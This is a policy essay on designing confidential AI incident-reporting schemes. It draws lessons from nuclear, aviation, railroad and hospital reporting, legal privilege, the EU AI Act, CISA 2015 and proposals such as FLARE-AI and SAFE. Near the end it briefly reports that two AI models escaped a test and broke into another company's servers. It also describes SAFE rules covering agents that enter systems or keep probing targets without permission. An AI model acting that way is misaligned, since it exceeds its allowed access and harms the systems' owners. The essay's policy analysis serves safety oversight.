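In 1977, a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, but recovered in time. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied the reactor, urged the company to send its customers clearer instructions. It had not done so by March 1979, when operators of another of its reactors, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, made a similar mistake and part of the core melted. Faithful reporting by every hospital would likewise tell an AI developer about near misses, but it would not ensure that the developer warned its other customers in time.

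The companies that ran US plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year. INPO collects reports of failures, works out which ones matter elsewhere and tells other plants what to change. About every two years, a team that includes staff from other plants visits each site and can check whether the plant has acted on earlier warnings. INPO then rates the plant. It does not publish the ratings, but it shares them with the industry's chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant has to face colleagues who know the rating.

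Those colleagues have good reason to care, because another serious accident could turn the public against every plant. Under US law, all reactor operators must also contribute if the damage from one accident exceeds that plant's own insurance. The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires its members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. A company that stayed out would lose its insurance as well as its peers' goodwill.

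A similar arrangement could lead the hospital to report. At a 10% risk that somebody would use the report against it, the hospital expected to lose $210,000 and gain $100,000 by reporting. It would therefore report if staying silent raised its insurance premiums by more than the difference, $110,000. But the insurer would have to find out that the hospital had stayed silent. INPO can find out when a plant stays silent because its teams visit plants and examine how they work. An AI insurer would need to inspect some of a deployer's logs.

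Nuclear plant operators share their failures partly because the public never sees INPO's findings. In 1992, a federal appeals court ruled that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could keep secret the reports INPO had voluntarily given it. But operators must separately report significant events to the NRC, which publishes most of those reports.

Peer pressure can also be slow. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the plant did not improve enough. The NRC shut the plant in 1987 after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then sent the company's board a scathing assessment, and the company's top executives soon left. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse discovered that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, although the NRC had warned operators about this kind of corrosion since 1988.

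The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) extended the approach to other countries in 1989, after the Chernobyl disaster. It also arranges confidential peer visits, but it has less power over its members because they answer to different regulators and insurers. Tokyo Electric belonged to WANO before the 2011 accident at its Fukushima plant.

US nuclear plants have had far fewer unplanned shutdowns since 1979, and INPO probably deserves some of the credit. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators improved their equipment and training, so nobody can isolate INPO's effect.

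### Whether the aviation model could work for AI

Wei and Heim compared reporting schemes in nine US industries. They looked at each scheme's goal, who sends and receives reports, the kind and severity of events it covers, whether reporting is compulsory, who knows the reporter's name, and what happens after a report. They found that schemes rarely combine learning with punishment, so an industry that wants both may need separate schemes.

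The nine industries all had well-established reporting, so the comparison describes mature schemes better than it explains why others failed. C3RS is the exception, and Wei and Heim cite it as a sign that the ASRS model does not transfer easily. They give four reasons to doubt that the ASRS model would suit AI.

AI developers may refuse to share information that could help a competitor. The four cases give this objection only limited support. None of the main reasons railroads gave GAO concerned competitors. Hospitals compete for patients, yet more than half work with patient safety organisations. Nuclear power is a poor test because many operators had local monopolies when INPO began. Wei and Heim's concern was also about developers, whereas a hospital that reports a missing allergy sends the information to its supplier. Device manufacturers were also suppliers to hospitals, and ignorance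 of the rules explains hospitals' failure to report better than competition does. Competition is a stronger objection when developers have to share reports with one another, or when a deployer's supplier is also its competitor.

ASRS analysts all know aviation, but reports about one AI model could come from hospitals, banks and schools. Medical devices also vary widely, from scanners to implants, but reports can still reach the right company because each device has a manufacturer. Wei and Heim describe the US National Response Center, which takes reports of both chemical spills and railroad accidents and passes each to the right agency. In the hospital scheme, incompatible formats delayed national learning for years, even within one sector. AI reports would need at least a common way to identify the model and version, which would be harder for an open-weight model that the deployer has fine-tuned.

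Unions help run some of aviation's other reporting programmes, but the AI industry has almost no unions. However, the large freight railroads stayed out of C3RS even though their strong unions support it. Unions can also withdraw their support. CBS News reported that when a train hit a backhoe near Chester, Pennsylvania, in 2016 and killed two workers, Amtrak's unions had temporarily left C3RS during a dispute over contracts and a zero-tolerance safety policy. INPO and the patient safety organisations do not depend on unions. A union can make an employer keep its promise to staff, but so can a law against retaliation. The nurse's own union or professional body may matter more than whether the AI developer's engineers have a union.

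A regulator that works closely with companies may start to protect them, a problem known as regulatory capture. This objection is the hardest to test, because secrecy can hide both honest cooperation and favouritism. One Class I railroad had the opposite fear. It told GAO that its review team's discussions could count against it in FRA inspections. In nuclear power, the NRC kept its own inspectors, its power to shut plants and a public record of serious events, so it did not have to rely on INPO. Wei and Heim's concern about capture is a good reason to keep similar powers outside any confidential scheme for AI.

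### What separates the schemes that worked

The four schemes differ in too many ways to prove which features matter most. Six conditions seem to account for most of their successes and failures:

1. **Whoever can punish the reporter has promised not to.** The FRA could not make this promise for employers, and the largest ones refused to make it for their whole workforce. For AI, the nurse needs a promise from the hospital, while the hospital needs protection from its regulator and from lawsuits.

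2. **Staying out or staying silent costs something.** INPO's members could lose their insurance. The big freight railroads broke a public promise at little apparent cost, and device rules did not make hospitals report when few people checked.

3. **People know what to report and what protection they will get.** Some C3RS review teams spent much of their meetings arguing about whether a worker qualified for protection. Hospital staff did not know the device rules, and courts disagreed about the privilege.

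4. **Reports arrive with enough detail and in time to be useful.** NASA's 30-day wait protects railroad workers but delays repairs. Developers would have a similar problem if a hospital deleted its logs before they could ask for them.

5. **Someone has the authority and money to make repairs, and to spread them.** C3RS teams could recommend a change, but managers decided whether to pay for it. INPO returns to check on plants. An AI scheme would need someone to check whether the developer had corrected the model and whether other deployers had installed the new version.

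6. **Serious harm has a separate, compulsory route.** Nuclear operators can speak frankly to INPO because the NRC learns about significant events in another way. Without such a route, a confidential scheme has to choose between protecting a hospital whose patient died and losing the trust of hospitals that report near misses.

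## Deciding what a reporter is protected from

ASRS offers individuals relief from one regulator's penalties. An AI deployer is an organisation, such as a hospital, and may worry less about a fine than about a lawsuit, a newspaper story or a competitor learning how it operates. No regulator can promise it protection from all of these, so a scheme for deployers has to combine several promises, each from someone who could cause the harm or forbid it.

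In the earlier example, the hospital stayed silent because reporting carried a 10% risk of $2 million in damage, an expected loss of $200,000, while the report was worth only $90,000 after the cost of preparing it. The last column of the table divides that $200,000 among the protections that could remove it, again using invented figures.

| Protection | Who can grant it | What it removes | What it leaves | Expected loss removed |
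|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiver of a regulator's penalty | The regulator | Fines and suspensions | A finding of violation, and lawsuits | $15,000 |
| Bar on use in enforcement | The regulator or a legislature | The report as evidence for the regulator | Cases built on other evidence | $5,000 |
| Privilege | Usually a legislature | The report as evidence in a lawsuit | Logs, records and witnesses | $100,000 |
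| Exemption from public-records requests | A legislature | Requests from journalists and competitors | Leaks and court orders | $40,000 |
| Protection of employees | The employer or a legislature | Dismissal and discipline | Subtler retaliation | None for the hospital |
| Developer's promise | The developer | Loss of the licence or support, and claims for breach of contract | Threats from everyone else | $10,000 |

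With privilege alone, the hospital would still expect to lose $100,000 by reporting, so it would stay silent. It would also stay silent with every protection except privilege, because its expected loss would be $130,000. Privilege and the regulator's waiver together would reduce the expected loss to $85,000, and the hospital would report. A bank that mainly feared competitors would need a different combination of protections, so a designer should ask deployers what they fear before asking a legislature for protections.

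### Protection from regulators and lawsuits

The FAA has a waiver for companies as well as for people who report to ASRS. Under its Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program, an airline that discovers it has broken a rule can tell the FAA and usually avoid a fine. The violation must be inadvertent, and the airline must report it before the FAA finds out, stop it immediately and fix the problem permanently.

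This fits the hospital better than ASRS does, because the reporter is an organisation and has to fix the problem to earn the waiver. A hospital usually cannot repair a model's weights as the developer could, so an AI version would have to accept a fix the hospital can make, such as checking every draft against the patient's allergy list.

A regulator that is barred from using a report in enforcement can still build a case from other evidence. For example, it could read about the missing allergies and then send inspectors for the logs. The FAA's ban makes this harder because its wording also covers information derived from a report. A simpler safeguard is to keep reports from enforcement staff, so they can't follow them up.

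Neither protection applies in a patient's lawsuit, where the hospital needs privilege. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) compares 11 reporting systems and lists a shield from civil liability for only four. One of the four is ASRS, but the FAA's waiver and its ban on using reports for enforcement restrict only the FAA. The ASRS entry may refer to "civil penalties", the FAA's term for its fines. A designer who copied ASRS believing that it blocks lawsuits would leave out privilege, the protection the hospital values most.

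### Protection from the public, the employer and the developer

A report to a government agency may become a public record. Before Congress passed a 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats, companies worried that journalists or attackers could obtain their trade secrets through Freedom of Information Act requests, according to the Washington think tank FDD (2025). The Act already exempts confidential business information, but a company has to trust an official, and perhaps a judge, to apply that exemption. An explicit exemption for incident reports is more predictable. California's SB 53 has one for the reports that AI developers must send to the state.

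Such an exemption may not cover the hospital's own copy of the report. If a county runs the hospital, a journalist could request that copy from the county under the state's records law. The exemption therefore has to cover every copy, whoever holds it. Even then, it cannot stop patients from going elsewhere if somebody leaks the hospital's name. Only confidentiality and careful de-identification reduce that risk.

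The nurse needs separate protection because the hospital can receive every promise in the table and still dismiss the nurse for reporting. In *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database*, a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Robusto recommends legal protection from retaliation for employees who report credible dangers to a national AI incident hub.

Existing whistleblower laws may not be enough to protect reporters. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, note that many of these laws focus on violations of the law, while a dangerous act may violate only a company's own policy. A model's omission of a patient's allergy may violate neither. They suggest that legislators consider protecting good-faith reports of risk, and ask whether contractors should also be protected. A hospital might well use contractors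 to maintain its model, and they may be the first to see a fault in the logs.

Protecting the nurse who reports directly can expose the hospital to a risk it did not choose, and the hospital may respond by restricting what staff can see. A scheme could reduce this problem by giving the hospital the same privilege no matter who files the report, and by allowing it a few days to file its own report and claim the regulator's waiver.

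The last promise has to come from the developer. Some open-weight licences forbid certain uses, and a detailed report might reveal that the hospital had unknowingly broken a term. The developer could then end the licence, withdraw support or sue. Developers' treatment of outside researchers gives customers some reason to worry. Bommasani and colleagues cite research showing that companies' terms of service often prohibit safety research, so researchers who find flaws risk bans or legal action. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour.

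A developer could promise not to end a contract, raise a price or bring a claim because of anything it learns from a report, and to keep reports from its sales staff. It could put the promise in the model's licence to cover hospitals that downloaded the weights and have no other agreement with it. The developer should keep the right to act against deliberate misuse. The promise would not bind patients or regulators, but a developer can make it without waiting for a legislature.

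### Why the logs stay open to a court

Suppose the hospital reports a missing allergy in March. In May the model omits another allergy, and the patient has a severe reaction and sues. If the March report is privileged, the patient's lawyer cannot demand it or show it to a jury. The lawyer can still demand the May draft, the prompt, the log and the medical chart, and question the nurse under oath about what the model did in March.

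American courts make the same distinction for conversations between lawyers and clients. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that privilege covers what a client tells a lawyer, but not the underlying facts. A client can refuse to reveal the conversation but cannot refuse to describe an event just because they described it to a lawyer.

CIRCIA, a 2022 US law that will require operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks, treats reports similarly. It keeps the report and any document created solely to prepare it out of court, but does not protect any other records.

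If privilege covered the logs as well as the report, a hospital could hide any damaging record by attaching it to a report. Protecting only the report still gives the hospital most of what it needs. Its lawyer worries about the extra damage a report could do in court, and the logs add none because a patient could have demanded them anyway.

Some extra risk remains, because the patient's lawyer can ask a manager whether the hospital knew before May that the model omitted allergies. What the hospital knew is a fact, so the manager must answer truthfully. The hospital's best defence is to have added a check in March, soon after it reported the fault. If it adds the check only after the May injury, Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence generally stops the patient from using it to prove negligence.

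Because of this distinction, the hospital should leave the logs in its ordinary systems and write its analysis in a separate document created only for the scheme. The developer will want a copy of the relevant log, and lawyers could seek that copy too. A statute could direct them to the hospital for the original, so that a patient loses no evidence and the developer does not become a convenient source of documents about its customers.

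### When a reporter should lose protection

ASRS denies its waiver for deliberate violations, crimes, accidents and late reports. Each exclusion needs some adjustment for AI.

**Intent.** A hospital that switched off a mandatory human check to save money should not escape a penalty by reporting the result. A harder case is a hospital that reports a fault and then keeps using the drafts unchecked. The first omission was inadvertent, but the hospital knowingly accepted the risk of later ones. The FAA deals with the equivalent case by requiring an airline to stop a violation when it discovers it.

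**Gross negligence.** Gailmard and colleagues would offer a safe harbour to organisations that report promptly and openly, unless there was "willful negligence or misconduct", but they do not define those terms. EU aviation law is more precise. It removes protection only for wilful misconduct, or for a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" combined with a profound failure of professional responsibility. In the second case, the failure must also cause foreseeable damage or seriously compromise safety. People could still disagree about whether this covers a tired doctor who signs 40 drafts without reading them. Reporters will probably trust a decision about their protection more if it comes from someone who does not also prosecute them.

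Privacy and medical laws can make some breaches criminal, so excluding every crime from protection could leave a hospital unprotected after an honest mistake. A narrower exclusion would cover only crimes that require intent, such as fraud or the destruction of evidence.

**Serious harm.** ASRS can exclude accidents because the NTSB investigates them. Most AI users have no equivalent investigator. If a scheme excludes reports of deaths and nobody else collects them, the developer may never hear about its model's worst failures. A confidential scheme should therefore exclude serious harm only where a mandatory reporting system covers it, and that system should pass the technical details to the developer.

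**Late reports.** A reporting deadline stops a deployer from waiting to see whether anyone finds out. But an AI fault can build up unnoticed for months, so the deadline should run from when the hospital recognises the fault, or should have, not from the first omission. It also has to be short enough that the logs can still be saved.

The table shows one way to combine these exclusions. It assumes a ten-day deadline.

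| What happened | Does the regulator waive the penalty? | Is the report privileged? |
|---|---|---|
| The nurse catches an omission, and the hospital reports it within ten days | Yes | Yes |
| The hospital reports three months after recognising the fault | No | Yes |
| The hospital reports on time but keeps using unchecked drafts | Not for the later omissions | Yes |
| A patient dies, and the hospital reports on time by the compulsory route | The regulator decides | Yes |
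| A manager deletes the logs and files a false report | No | No |

The hospital loses the waiver much more easily than the privilege. When it writes a report, it cannot know whether somebody will later call its conduct grossly negligent. If that judgement could also let a court see the report, a cautious lawyer would advise against writing it. A regulator can still withhold the waiver and punish bad conduct without using the report as evidence.

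### What the law already requires

A regulator can waive a penalty only if it could have imposed one. The main reporting duties for AI deployers are not yet in force.

The EU's AI Act contains the most direct reporting requirement. Under Article 26(5), a deployer that identifies a serious incident involving a high-risk system must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The provider is whoever puts the AI system on the market or into service, and may not be the developer of the model inside it. High-risk systems include some medical devices and systems used in hiring.

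The same paragraph covers some hazards. If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider or distributor and the authority, and suspend use. If the hospital's system were high-risk, this duty might apply to the omission that the nurse caught, even though nobody was harmed. But because the hospital would have to stop using the system, it would have a strong reason to decide that one missing allergy posed no such risk.

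Neither duty applies yet. Pustozerova and colleagues explain that amendments to the Act have postponed its high-risk requirements, which include Article 26. The requirements will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices.

Article 73, which requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, has applied since 2 August 2026. Sidhu and colleagues list its deadlines as two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents. But the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk are in the same chapter as the postponed requirements. If those rules are postponed too, Article 73 may have little practical effect before December 2027.

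The Act may also fail to get a report from the hospital to the developer. A hospital that builds a high-risk system from open weights and puts it into service for its own use may itself be the provider. It would then have to report a serious incident to the authorities, but Article 26(5) would not require it to contact the developer of the original weights, because the provider it has to inform would be the hospital itself.

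Once Article 26 applies, a deployer that breaches it could face a fine of up to €15 million or, for most companies, 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. A waiver would then have some value for a European deployer, as the FAA's waiver does for a pilot.

American state laws on frontier AI (the most capable models) bind developers, not their customers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, uses California's definition of such an incident, according to Sidhu and colleagues. A developer cannot report an incident that its customer doesn't disclose to it, so these laws do little about failures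 in self-hosted models. California also lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, but the error the nurse caught falls far below that threshold.

### Combining a duty to report with protection

European aviation has for years combined a duty to report with protection for reporters, even though the duty forces people to confess to mistakes for which they could otherwise be punished. Under EU Regulation 376/2014, pilots, controllers, mechanics and others must report listed safety events within 72 hours. Their employer then has another 72 hours to pass the report to the authorities. The listed events include many that hurt nobody, so the duty covers near misses as well as accidents. People can report other events voluntarily.

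The Regulation protects people who make either kind of report. Subject to national criminal law, governments must not start proceedings over inadvertent violations they learn about only from a report. Employers may not penalise staff for what they report, and the authorities must remove personal details before recording an event in their databases. The protection does not cover wilful misconduct or the severe disregard of risk described above.

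Pustozerova and colleagues cite the Regulation as evidence that a duty to report is compatible with non-punitive treatment, and suggest a similar approach for Article 73. The Regulation does show that legislators can write both into one law, but not that people report everything they should. Most of its protections are for individual workers, so a version for AI deployers would have to extend them to organisations, which have more lawyers and more to lose in court.

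The phrase "only from a report" also gives a hospital a reason to report quickly if it expects the fault to come to light anyway. It is protected if it reports first, but not if it waits until a patient complains, because the authorities then have another source.

Gailmard and colleagues propose requiring organisations to report a narrow set of severe events, such as safety-critical failures and security breaches, and letting them report less serious ones voluntarily. A narrow duty is easier to comply with and keeps important reports from getting lost among trivial ones. The agency in charge could widen the duty as it learned which events mattered.

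They also suggest requiring developers to report, while leaving reports from deployers and users voluntary. Bommasani and colleagues recommend the same division. It makes sense for hosted models, where the developer has the logs, but the developer of a self-hosted model may not know that anything has happened. The hospital should have to report serious harm, while reports of near misses, such as the one the nurse caught, should remain voluntary. The hospital would then mainly need an assurance that its compulsory reports will not give a patient's lawyer new evidence, along with enough protection for voluntary reports to make them worthwhile.

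People may not report incidents even when they are required to. Bommasani and colleagues cite low compliance with compulsory reporting of adverse reactions to vaccines, and suggest combining reporting duties with safe harbours or other incentives. Gailmard and colleagues point out that voluntary systems can also receive too few reports, even when they offer liability protection.

### A US law whose protection keeps expiring

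Robusto argues that creating a national AI incident hub by statute would give people confidence that it would last and keep their information secure, but the closest American precedent suggests that a statute can also be an unreliable basis for such a hub.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share signs of a cyberattack, or ways to defend against one, with the federal government or one another. It limits their liability for sharing and restricts the government's use of the information in regulatory enforcement, according to WilmerHale's *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set to Expire* (2025). The Act also exempts the information from public-records laws and the sharing from antitrust enforcement, according to Lawfare, a publication on national security law.

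The Act also provides that a company does not give up an existing privilege by sharing information with the federal government. This addresses one fear of the lawyers in the cyberattack study, though it does not make an ordinary document privileged. An AI scheme would need a similar rule for findings that a deployer sends to a private developer.

These protections are due to expire on 11 December 2026. They first lapsed on 30 September 2025, and Mondaq, a legal publisher, warned that they would not cover exchanges after that date. Congress revived them on 12 November, but only until 30 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). They lapsed again for a few days before Congress extended them to 30 September (Inside Privacy). A stopgap funding bill then set the current expiry date (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*).

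A longer renewal of the law that protects companies when they report cyberattacks has wide support but has stalled in Congress. Starks (2026) reported in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that the House's version of the annual defence bill would extend the law for ten years, but the Senate's would not. Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, will support a long extension only if Congress also restricts what he regards as government pressure on online speech.

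The uncertainty seems to have done limited damage so far. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Michael Daniel, who leads an alliance of companies that share threat information, said he had not seen "too much change". But he thought the law's uncertain status might have discouraged new organisations from starting to share. All participants in an AI scheme would be new, so uncertainty could harm it more than it harms an established alliance.

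Legal protection was not enough to sustain sharing even before the law first lapsed. *CISA 2015 Reauthorization*, an analysis by the law firm Wiley, said that sharing with the Department of Homeland Security had fallen to an all-time low. It attributed this partly to continuing fears about liability, but also to the narrow range of information the law covered, the lack of useful information in return and too much low-value material. Wiley advises companies on such matters and favoured stronger protections, so its emphasis on liability deserves some caution.

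The 2015 Act would not cover the hospital's report, because no attacker caused the model to omit an allergy. Daniel thought the Act's definitions could cover many AI threats but would benefit from an update that mentioned, for example, distillation attacks, in which someone uses a model's answers to train a copy. A new law for AI failures could avoid one weakness of the Act by making its privilege permanent. If legislators want an expiry date to prompt a review of the scheme, they can apply it only to new reports and keep existing ones protected, as the 2015 Act does for information shared before a lapse.

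### Whether immunity shelters wrongdoing

Protection may let an organisation escape punishment it deserves and deny an injured person the most candid account of what went wrong. The first of these happened at Southwest Airlines.

In March 2007, Southwest discovered that it had missed mandatory inspections for cracks in the fuselages of 46 Boeing 737s. It had flown them nearly 60,000 times while the inspections were overdue. The airline told the FAA through the voluntary disclosure programme, which required it to stop the violation at once. Instead, it flew the planes on 1,451 more flights over the next eight days. The FAA's principal maintenance inspector for the airline knowingly allowed this. When Southwest inspected the planes, it found cracks in several.

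Two other FAA inspectors, Charalambe Boutris and Douglas Peters, raised the alarm and testified to Congress in April 2008. The FAA had proposed a $10.2 million fine in March, about a year after the airline's disclosure, and Southwest agreed in 2009 to pay $7.5 million. The Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded that the FAA office responsible for Southwest had developed an overly collaborative relationship with the airline.

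The programme's rules did not protect this conduct, as defenders of immunity can fairly point out, because Southwest had not stopped the violation. But an exclusion achieves little if one official applies it in private and has grown close to the company. The case supports having a second official, from outside the office that deals with the deployer, confirm that the violation has ended before the regulator grants a waiver. It also supports keeping whistleblowers free to go outside the scheme, since Boutris and Peters did what the FAA's supervision had failed to do.

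Southwest's disclosure at least put the missed inspections on record. Nobody can know what would have happened without the programme. The airline might have completed the inspections and said nothing, or the FAA might have discovered that they were missed and imposed a fine sooner.

Nobody was hurt at Southwest, so the case does not test the second danger, the loss of evidence for victims. Suppose, for illustration, that hospitals discover 100 serious faults in their models each year and report ten in writing without privilege, or 50 with it. Privilege prevents patients from using the ten reports that would have existed anyway. The other 40 would not have existed without privilege, so patients lose nothing by being unable to use them, and they gain if the developer repairs the faults. The argument weakens as the number of reports made without privilege rises. If a duty to report already produced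 45 written reports, privilege would keep those 45 from patients and add only five more.

The patient can still get the logs, but they only partly make up for losing access to the privileged analysis. That analysis might explain in a paragraph why the model omitted an allergy. The hospital's engineers may need a week to work this out from the logs, and a patient would have to hire an expert to do the same, perhaps after the hospital had replaced the model.

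A scheme could narrow this gap by requiring a hospital that reports an injury to keep the logs and the exact version of the model until the deadline for lawsuits has passed. It could also require the hospital to give the patient a plain factual account, including what the draft omitted, who checked it and when the hospital first saw the fault. The hospital's opinions about blame and its recommendations for repair would stay in the privileged report.

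## Choosing who receives reports and getting repairs from the developer

Even if the hospital has all the legal protection it needs and has written up the missing allergy, it still has to decide where to send the report. The developer can correct the model but may be a supplier the hospital doesn't want to upset. A regulator might be able to force a correction but could punish the hospital. A third party could instead receive the report and deal with the developer on the hospital's behalf.

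### Five possible recipients

| Recipient | Trust | Expertise | Funding | Legal power | Access to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Low if it competes with the deployer or could end its licence | Knows the model, but not the hospital's work | Its own budget | Only its contract or licence | Complete |
| Regulator | Low, because it can punish | Usually one sector | Public money or fees | Can demand records and sometimes repairs | Good only if it also regulates the developer |
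| Public agency that does not regulate | Higher, because it cannot punish | Has to hire specialists | Public money, which legislators can cut | Usually none | Depends on goodwill |
| Industry body | Good among members | Members' engineers | Members' fees | Only its membership rules | Good if the developer is a member |
| University or charity | Often good | Varies widely | Grants and contracts | None | Depends on goodwill |

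Reporting directly to the developer is the shortest route to a repair, but developers are not always ready to receive reports. Wei and Heim note that some have no channel for reporting harm, and that existing forms do not always capture what happened. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by developers, security organisations and incident databases, and found that only three accepted anonymous reports. It also found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors whose models may have the same flaw. A developer may also hide what it learns, as Olympus did with infections from its medical scopes.

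Regulators have the power that other recipients lack. According to Wei and Heim, letting the public report to regulators has made products safer, especially where the regulator can act on the reports. But a regulator may avoid asking for reports that would make its own work look bad. The hospital's regulator may also have no authority over the developer. Mengesha and colleagues explain that in the EU, developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" must report serious incidents to the EU AI Office, but deployers of those models need not. The office that supervises the developer might therefore never see the hospital's report.

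A public agency that does not regulate, such as NASA, has less reason to fear embarrassing reports, but it usually cannot order a repair. The NTSB, also not a regulator, gets companies to cooperate partly by giving those that take part in an investigation access to its information. An AI agency could similarly give developers early access to findings about their models if they agreed to respond to them.

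An industry body can put pressure on its members, as INPO does in the nuclear industry, but not on a developer that doesn't join. Universities and charities have even less power. Wei and Heim observe that independent AI incident databases lack support from industry and government, and eight of the nine industries they studied also have other reporting systems. As of January 2025, no AI incident reporting system committed a government or company to respond, according to *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025).

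Staffing matters as much as the type of organisation. Bommasani and colleagues list conditions for reporting systems to work well, including enough staff to review reports, forms that are easy to use and change, and a way to pass reports to whoever can act on them. For a self-hosted model, a public agency with no power to punish but a legal right to an answer from the developer would probably suit the hospital best. Until one exists, the hospital could report minor faults directly to the developer and use a university coordinator for any faults it is nervous about disclosing.

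### Proposals for an AI reporting body

Several proposals borrow from aviation but differ on who should receive the reports. Avin and colleagues suggested in 2021 that companies could disclose incidents anonymously to a trusted third party, which would need to provide a secure portal and explain publicly how it anonymised them. In 2023, Kris Shrishak, a fellow at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, called for a voluntary, confidential and non-punitive system for reporting AI near misses. Such a system would collect events like the nurse's catch. Shrishak argued that catalogues based on media reports do not prevent incidents, and that developers, designers and deployers all need an incentive to share what they know.

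*Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposes a national hub for reports, probably at the standards agency NIST, in a plan published by the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group. It favors NIST because the agency works closely with industry but does not enforce rules. Reporters could reveal their identity only to the hub's staff. Those who let the hub share a redacted version of their report could get earlier or fuller access to other reports, which would reduce free riding.

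Two features of the plan could discourage the hospital from reporting. The hub's staff might share incidents with the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, although Croxton and colleagues say the hub should try to minimise retribution against organisations that report voluntarily. Lawyers who advise companies after cyberattacks already worry about information spreading this way. The plan would also guarantee that only government agencies could see sensitive details of AI systems. This might reassure a developer that reports its own failures, but a hospital's report is of little use unless its technical details reach the developer.

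Croxton and colleagues estimate that the hub would cost $10–25 million a year. They base the upper figure on the $73.9 million that a compulsory programme for reporting cyberattacks received in 2024, but do not explain how they scaled it down. At the $750 that NASA spends on each railroad report, $10 million would cover about 13,000 reports. Reports about AI could cost more if the hub's staff had to run the models.

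CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes a mix of compulsory reports, voluntary reports and reports from the public, all sent to an independent outside body. A single authority would set minimum requirements that different agencies could adapt. The hospital could report to a health agency and a bank to a financial one, and both would supply the same basic facts about the model. CSET also wants an independent agency to investigate serious incidents, as the NTSB does. Its plan would make good use of each sector's expertise, but reports of one AI fault could be scattered across several agencies unless somebody combined them.

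FLARE-AI lets the reporter choose who receives a report. It is an open-source website, built with advice from 49 experts, that turns answers to a form into a standard report and suggests where to send it. The hospital can choose recipients from a list of developers, agencies and databases, or download its report and send it to nobody. FLARE-AI stores nothing centrally by default, whereas Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025), which came out of earlier work by some of the same researchers, had recommended a central organisation to sort and coordinate reports.

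This gives the hospital a great deal of control, but because the website keeps no reports, the people who run it cannot phone the nurse with a question or notice that five hospitals have described the same fault. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, one of the recipients, can do both. It has long coordinated repairs of software flaws among the companies they affect. According to the university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, the center's staff will review reports that arrive through FLARE-AI and arrange disclosure with developers and others where needed.

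Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) acknowledge in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that the FLARE-AI site delivered reports to only a few organisations when it opened in July 2026. Security researchers had tried early versions on real flaws they had found, which helped improve the form. Nobody has yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs.

In October 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a voluntary pilot for sharing reports of AI failures and near misses across borders, partly because most safety information now comes from developers. EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026) mentions plans for expert talks but no timetable.

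### What SAFE would require

The most detailed industry proposal is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, published it for comment on 4 August 2026. Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting. All five belong to the Open Secure AI Alliance, which formed a week before publication, after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face's servers. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) names several large deployers as members, including Capital One and Visa.

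Members would have to report an AI system that enters or exploits someone else's system without permission, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission. They would also report certain near misses. It would make no difference that nobody meant any harm, or that the operator believed the target was a simulation. Members would have to keep the prompts, the record of the agent's steps, its use of tools, and the identities, permissions and credentials it had, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*. Axios and Cybersecurity Dive give these deadlines:

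| Deadline | What the member would do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notify affected organisations |
| 72 hours | Tell customers about a credible exposure of their data |
| Four business days | Send SAFE a first, confidential report |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary report, subject to security, legal and investigative limits |
| 90 days | Give an update on repairs |

These rules would probably apply if the hospital's model emailed a patient's record to a stranger. They probably would not cover a missing allergy, because the model did not break into or leak anything. According to *SAFE Explained*, published by the security company Mitiga, Mitiga's Brandon James Allen has argued for a wider scope, pointing out that an incident is sometimes something the AI failed to do.

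The repair deadline would also be awkward for a self-hosting deployer. If the hospital filed the report, it would presumably owe SAFE the 90-day update, although only the developer could correct the original weights. SAFE would work better for the hospital if developers in the alliance had to meet the same deadline after receiving someone else's report.

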